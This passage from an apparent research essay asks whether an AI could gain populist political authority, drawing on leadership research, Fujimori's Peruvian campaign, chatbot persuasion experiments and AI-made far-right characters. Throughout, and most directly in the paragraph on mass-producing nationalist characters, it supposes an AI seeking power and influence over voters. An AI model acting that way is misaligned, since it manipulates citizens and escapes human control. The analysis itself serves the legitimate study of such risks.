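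The conflict with populism may be weaker than it looks, because people can resent experts as a class without rejecting everything they know. Hague objected mostly to the liberal elite's attitude, and a patient chatbot may not provoke the same resentment. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, also expects AI to reduce experts' power. His example of the old kind of authority is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 and answered a critic by saying, in effect, that he was a doctor and the critic wasn't. A chatbot that let people question such a man on equal terms could spread a lot of expert opinion and still seem to be on their side against the experts. However, most users see chatbots as leaning left, and a right-wing populist might think the same patient answers were just a friendlier way of presenting the establishment's views.

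## National and ethnic belonging: whether an AI can speak as one of the people

Populist leaders usually claim to belong to the people they speak for. Even a billionaire can say that he grew up in the country and will have to live with whatever happens to it. An AI couldn't truthfully say this even if nobody owned it. This matters to the extent that people support leaders because they see them as one of their own.

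### Why people want a leader who is one of them

Reicher, Haslam and Platow (2018) start from the premise in *Shared social identity in leadership* that a leader always leads a particular group, such as a party, a religion or a country. Members who feel they share an identity expect to agree with one another, and they trust and help one another more. So they are more willing to let a fellow member tell them what the group stands for.

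Reicher and colleagues stress being "prototypical", which means embodying whatever members think makes their group different from others. A prototypical member needn't be average. A rich man can be prototypical of a group of mostly poor people if, for example, they think of themselves as plain-spoken and hard-working and see him the same way.

*Advancing the social identity theory of leadership* (Steffens, Munt and colleagues, 2021) combined 128 sets of results from 32,834 people and found that being prototypical of their group had a moderate-to-large effect on how people judged and responded to leaders. The effect was stronger when researchers measured how close a leader came to the group's ideal member rather than its average one. It was also stronger in groups that had existed for longer, which would be a disadvantage for an AI presented as a national leader. But research of this kind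 also covers workplaces and sports teams, so the effect in national politics could be quite different.

Reicher and colleagues argue that leaders also have to act for the group and achieve what it wants, and that they can partly define the group so that they fit it. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers feared that his paralysis would disqualify him from high office, but in the 1936 election he displayed it as a sign that he understood a country crippled by the Depression.

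An AI might claim that in a sense it comes from ordinary people, because it learned from what they have written. But that text came from many countries, and companies took much of it without asking, so the claim could easily remind people of a grievance. Leaders also can't define a group however they like, because its members have their own ideas about who they are.

An AI looks more likely to win support by acting for the group than by claiming to belong to it. Steffens and colleagues found that being prototypical of the group mattered less when a leader served its interests. People who would never think of an AI as one of them might still follow it if it had done a lot for them. The nationalist AfD accepted help from Elon Musk, who isn't German, though Germans would hold any office he helped it win.

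### What a shared ethnicity is worth in votes

Experiments on human candidates give some idea of what an AI would lose by having no ethnicity. Participants judge invented candidates whose race or ethnicity varies. *Race/ethnicity in candidate experiments* pooled 43 such experiments, with a combined sample of 305,632. On average, belonging to a minority changed a candidate's rating by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But minority participants rated candidates who shared their ethnicity 7.9 points higher.

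If a minority makes up 30% of the electorate and its preference for candidates of its own ethnicity carries over fully into votes, such a candidate would gain about 2.4 points overall (0.3 × 7.9). An AI would not get those points, but neither would a human candidate from outside the group. The handicap is real in a close election but minor in most others.

Majority voters also vary widely around that average. White Democrats in the United States have come to prefer Black candidates in experiments, whereas Japanese voters who feel threatened by ethnic minorities tend to rate minority candidates lower. Studies of real elections often find that majority voters favour their own group, so survey experiments may understate the penalty. An AI would probably face the most resistance from people who feel threatened by outsiders, on whom nationalist populists depend for much of their support.

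All of these candidates were human, and most readers presumably assumed they were citizens. Nobody knows whether voters would treat an AI as another candidate from outside their group or as something much stranger.

### The argument that an AI can't belong

People usually recognise a fellow national by birthplace, ancestry, language and upbringing. An AI can speak the language very well but has none of the rest. It also does not share the nation's fate. If a president ruins the economy, his own relatives and neighbours suffer, which gives voters some reason to think he will be careful. An AI would lose nothing if a hospital closed, and its maker can run it in another country.

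Shared fate seems the most important of these, because it affects what a leader will do in office. But even human leaders share the people's fate less than the phrase suggests, since a rich president can send his children to school abroad.

An AI may also seem foreign. A Peruvian might think of ChatGPT as American, and an American might think of DeepSeek as Chinese. This doesn't appear to put people off much in everyday use, since Nigerians and Indians trust ChatGPT far more than Americans do. But Nigerians might care a great deal about where a chatbot came from if it asked for power over them.

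### How Fujimori won as the son of immigrants

Alberto Fujimori's victory in Peru in 1990 shows that a candidate can be ethnically distant from most voters and still present himself as one of them. He was an agronomist whose parents had come from Japan. Degregori and Grompone (1991) report in *Elecciones 1990 Demonios y redentores en el nuevo Perú* that he had trouble speaking correct Spanish. Until the third week of March he was one of five minor candidates polling at 1% or 2%. On 8 April he won 24.6% of the vote, against 27.6% for the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, who led an alliance of the right. Fujimori won the run-off in June by 57% to 33.5%.

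His slogan was "a president like you". He campaigned on a tractor and promised "honesty, technology and work". One of his running mates was a Quechua-speaking businessman from Cusco. When attacks on his ancestry began, he described the election as a contest between the "little whites" on one side and a "little Chinese man" and his "little cholos" on the other. (Cholo is a common and often derogatory word for Peruvians of Andean descent who have moved away from traditional indigenous life.)

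Fujimori's opponents helped him by attacking his origins. A spokesman for Vargas Llosa's alliance said that Peru's unwritten "historical constitution" wouldn't allow a first-generation Peruvian to become president, though Vargas Llosa himself rejected such attacks. Others objected that Fujimori's mother didn't speak Spanish. Degregori points out that most adult Peruvians had mothers who spoke Spanish badly or not at all, so the insult applied to their families too.

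He also explains why a man of Japanese descent could seem closer to poor Peruvians than a white man did. Many Asian immigrants had arrived as contract labourers, lived in poor city neighbourhoods and faced discrimination because they weren't white. Migration, mostly from the countryside to the cities, was also the central experience of many voters' lives. In the five Andean departments with the largest share of Quechua and Aymara people, Fujimori beat Vargas Llosa by 67% to 14%.

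Ethnicity was only part of the reason Peruvians chose Fujimori over Vargas Llosa. Peru had hyperinflation, and Vargas Llosa had promised a painful economic shock to end it. Country Studies' *The 1990 Campaign and Elections* doubts that Fujimori's claim to be like the majority was very credible, and notes that the poor found his message easier to accept than shock therapy. In one survey, more than half of his voters said they chose him for his political independence.

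Fujimori's ethnic advantage also depended on his opponent. In 2000 he faced Alejandro Toledo, who came from a poor Andean family and called himself a cholo. Toledo's crowds chanted "¡Cholo sí, Chino no!", and Fujimori did worse in provinces where most people had grown up speaking an indigenous language than elsewhere. An AI that seemed tolerable next to a resented member of the elite might likewise lose its appeal once a candidate with local roots entered the race.

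The comparison with an AI also fails in more basic ways. Fujimori grew up in Peru, in a family that had been through some of the same things as his voters' families. When opponents called him foreign, many voters heard an attack on people like themselves, but hardly anyone would take it personally if opponents called an AI foreign or inhuman.

A chatbot from a very rich Californian company might remind voters of Vargas Llosa. Degregori thinks his candidacy looked too *pituca*, a word for rich and mostly white Peruvians who speak English, shop in Miami and look down on people of Andean origin. Degregori also suggests that Andean voters associated progress with tractors, computers and engineers, which might help a chatbot a little. But he suggests that they associated writers with centuries of domination by people who controlled the written word, so a chatbot's writing might count against it.

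### Whether belonging to no group looks neutral

In a divided country, an AI might benefit from having no ethnicity. Many medieval Italian cities hired their chief magistrate, the *podestà*, from another city, because a stranger was less likely to favour a local faction. People who fear that a rival group will control the police or the courts might similarly prefer a machine that belongs to neither side.

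Neutrality between ethnic groups would suit an AI serving as a judge or an administrator, but it is less useful to a populist, who has to take sides. Reicher and colleagues note that people expect their leaders to favour their own group over others, and often reject leaders who treat the groups alike. An AI could say that it is neutral between ethnic groups but sides with all of them against the elite. That would be consistent, but people would have to care more about opposing the elite than about their rivalries with one another.

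The AI would also find it hard to stay neutral. Sooner or later it would have to decide which language to use in schools or who should get disputed land, and the people it decided against would look for bias in how its makers had trained it.

Chatbots may currently benefit from how few people have made up their minds about them. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that most participants who had read no warning didn't have strong opinions about ChatGPT's political bias, and they suggest that apparent neutrality may be one reason chatbots persuade people. Participants who had read the strongest warning were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. People in politics already give such warnings. Trump has often called AI "woke", and left-wing organisers have started a "QuitGPT" campaign. An AI that asked for power would presumably attract many more warnings.

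### Chatbots with a nationality or a party

The best experiment on a chatbot's nationality is in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026). In April 2026, 403 American adults each had a three-round debate with a chatbot that argued against their opinion. Some read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. They debated either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

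The chatbot changed people's views substantially under both names, and its nationality made no detectable difference to how much their views changed or how often they conceded a point or argued back. This is surprising for the surveillance topic, where a Chinese origin might have seemed especially suspicious. People who were defensive about their nation's greatness changed their minds less with both the American and the Chinese chatbot.

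Before the conversation, the label did lower participants' "human-like" trust in the Chinese model, meaning trust in its good intentions and integrity, but not their trust in its competence. For an AI that wanted power and not just agreement, this lower trust may matter more than the label's lack of effect on persuasion.

Liu and colleagues didn't ask about power, and both companies were fictional. An American label also falls far short of making a chatbot an American. Their sample was better educated than the country, with 53% holding at least a bachelor's degree compared with 37% of Americans.

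Reminding people that they are talking to a machine seems to do little to make it less persuasive or likeable. In the British experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, support for the policy rose by 13.1 points among people who saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI and by 12.6 among those who didn't. The label also had little or no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, and the analysis ruled out a difference of more than about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but people who hadn't seen it had probably guessed that they were talking to an AI anyway.

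A chatbot can take on a party more easily than a nationality. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which the instructions presented a chatbot as a Democrat or a Republican. Most participants rated its accuracy in representing that party's views at or above the midpoint of the scale. A party consists largely of shared opinions, so a chatbot that expresses them well has most of what it needs to speak for one. Nationality depends less on shared opinions, since people can disagree about almost everything and still regard each other as Peruvian.

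No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have varied a voice agent's accent or ethnicity and then tested whether people would give it political authority. A local accent might make an AI more likeable, or it might seem like an impersonation, particularly to people who have suffered for having that accent.

### Amelia and Danny Bones

People have already used AI to make nationalist characters, and some have found large audiences. Amelia, a purple-haired goth schoolgirl, began as a character in Pathways, an educational game about the risks of extremism. The Star's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far-right* (2026) reports that Britain's interior ministry funded the game for secondary schools in north-east England. The organisation Shout Out UK made the game, and Amelia was supposed to show pupils how someone might draw them into far-right politics.

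Far-right users adopted her instead. *AI-generated British schoolgirl becomes far-right social media meme*, published by Hiru News, cites an analysis by Logically, a company that monitors disinformation, which traced the meme to an anonymous account's post on X on 9 January 2026. That post had 1.4 million views within weeks, and posts about Amelia rose from about 500 a day to 10,000. According to Kotaku, however, she first became popular on Reddit and then spread to X, where users made hundreds of pictures of her with Grok.

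In these pictures and videos, Amelia drinks pints in pubs, reads Harry Potter and fights in famous British battles, KEYT reports. She also violently deports migrants. One anonymous influencer called her an "icon of resistance", according to eNCA's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far right*. The activist Tommy Robinson planned to have her "speak" at a rally (Black Belt News Network's *'Catchy' and 'sexualised' memes are being used to spread messages of hate*). Others wanted to make money from her, and an Amelia cryptocurrency soon appeared.

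Amelia had unlikely origins for a nationalist rebel. The government paid for her as a warning against the far right, and an American chatbot owned by a billionaire drew many of her pictures. Her fans don't seem to have minded, and taking her from the government was probably part of the fun. As with GPT-4o, dislike of the maker didn't carry over to the creation. But the fans could make Amelia say whatever they liked, whereas a company decides how its own AI behaves.

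The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that Advance UK, a registered party to the right of Reform UK, had paid for content featuring Danny Bones, a skinhead rapper made with AI. The head of Shout Out UK, which had made Amelia's game, called this the first documented case of a British party paying an AI influencer of this kind. TikTok blocked the account of the Node Project, the group behind the character. In August, Williamson, Childs and Webb (2026), in *Revealed*, identified two of the men responsible, a successful music producer and an animator. Nobody appears to have measured whether fans lost interest once they knew who was behind him.

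People who produce nationalist content don't have to live in the country it is aimed at. *Hate for profit* (2026), from the extremism think tank ISD, describes a commercial network in Sri Lanka that targeted Britain with anti-migrant messages for profit. Evidently, complaints about immigration can find a British audience without coming from a British person, at least while the audience doesn't know who is writing.

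All of these cases involve displaying an identity marker, such as a flag, an accent or a pint of beer. Membership is different because other members have to agree to it. Anyone can generate a picture of a girl with a Union Jack, so such a picture isn't evidence of loyalty. Amelia's fans don't need that evidence because they treat her as a mascot, much as earlier generations treated Britannia. People didn't care where Britannia was born, but they also didn't expect her to make political decisions such as setting taxes.

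A misaligned AI could still use such characters without being accepted as a member of the group itself. It could produce them in large numbers and leave human nationalists to spread them. That would give the AI influence over what people see, but the nationalists would hold the authority unless they depended on the AI for more than the characters.

### Whether a national model would help

Several countries have funded their own AI models. The United Arab Emirates has Falcon, and in 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, whose training text included Swiss German and Romansh. A government could present such a model as part of the nation, as some do with a public broadcaster or an airline.

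No experiment appears to have tested whether state backing changes how people see an AI's origin. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a domestic label might improve trust in an AI's intentions without making the AI more persuasive. A state-backed model would handle local languages better and store its data in the country, which would weaken the charge that it serves foreigners.

A national model belongs to the state, and populists generally think the wrong people run the state. In a country with several ethnic groups, people would also ask which group had chosen the model's training text. State backing would probably help most where a populist party already governed and could present the model as its own. The AI would then be part of the government, and anyone calling it an outsider would have to argue that the government was still fighting an elite elsewhere.

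### Nation and class

Nationalist populists who exclude people by ancestry would also exclude an AI, because it has no ancestors. If it claimed membership anyway, it would be attacking the rule its audience cares about most. These populists could still accept it as a tool against migrants or a foreign power, but a movement can use a foreign ally like this for years without considering it as a leader.

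Left populists usually define the people by class, which seems more open because someone can join the working class by working, wherever their parents came from. But an AI earns no wages and pays no rent, its owners are the people the left attacks most, and many workers expect it to take their jobs. It might say that it works all day for a rich company without pay, which is true in a way, but a trucker who has just lost his job to it would probably feel little solidarity.

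The two kinds of populism also overlap. In Peru's 2006 election, Ulises Humala ran on an ideology that proclaimed the superiority of the "copper-coloured race" and won 0.2% of the vote. His brother Ollanta, who reached the run-off, used indigenous symbols and attacked the rich, but his idea of the people included almost anyone who lived in Peru. He also blamed foreign companies for impoverishing the country, so even his inclusive campaign would have counted an AI from one of them among the people's opponents.
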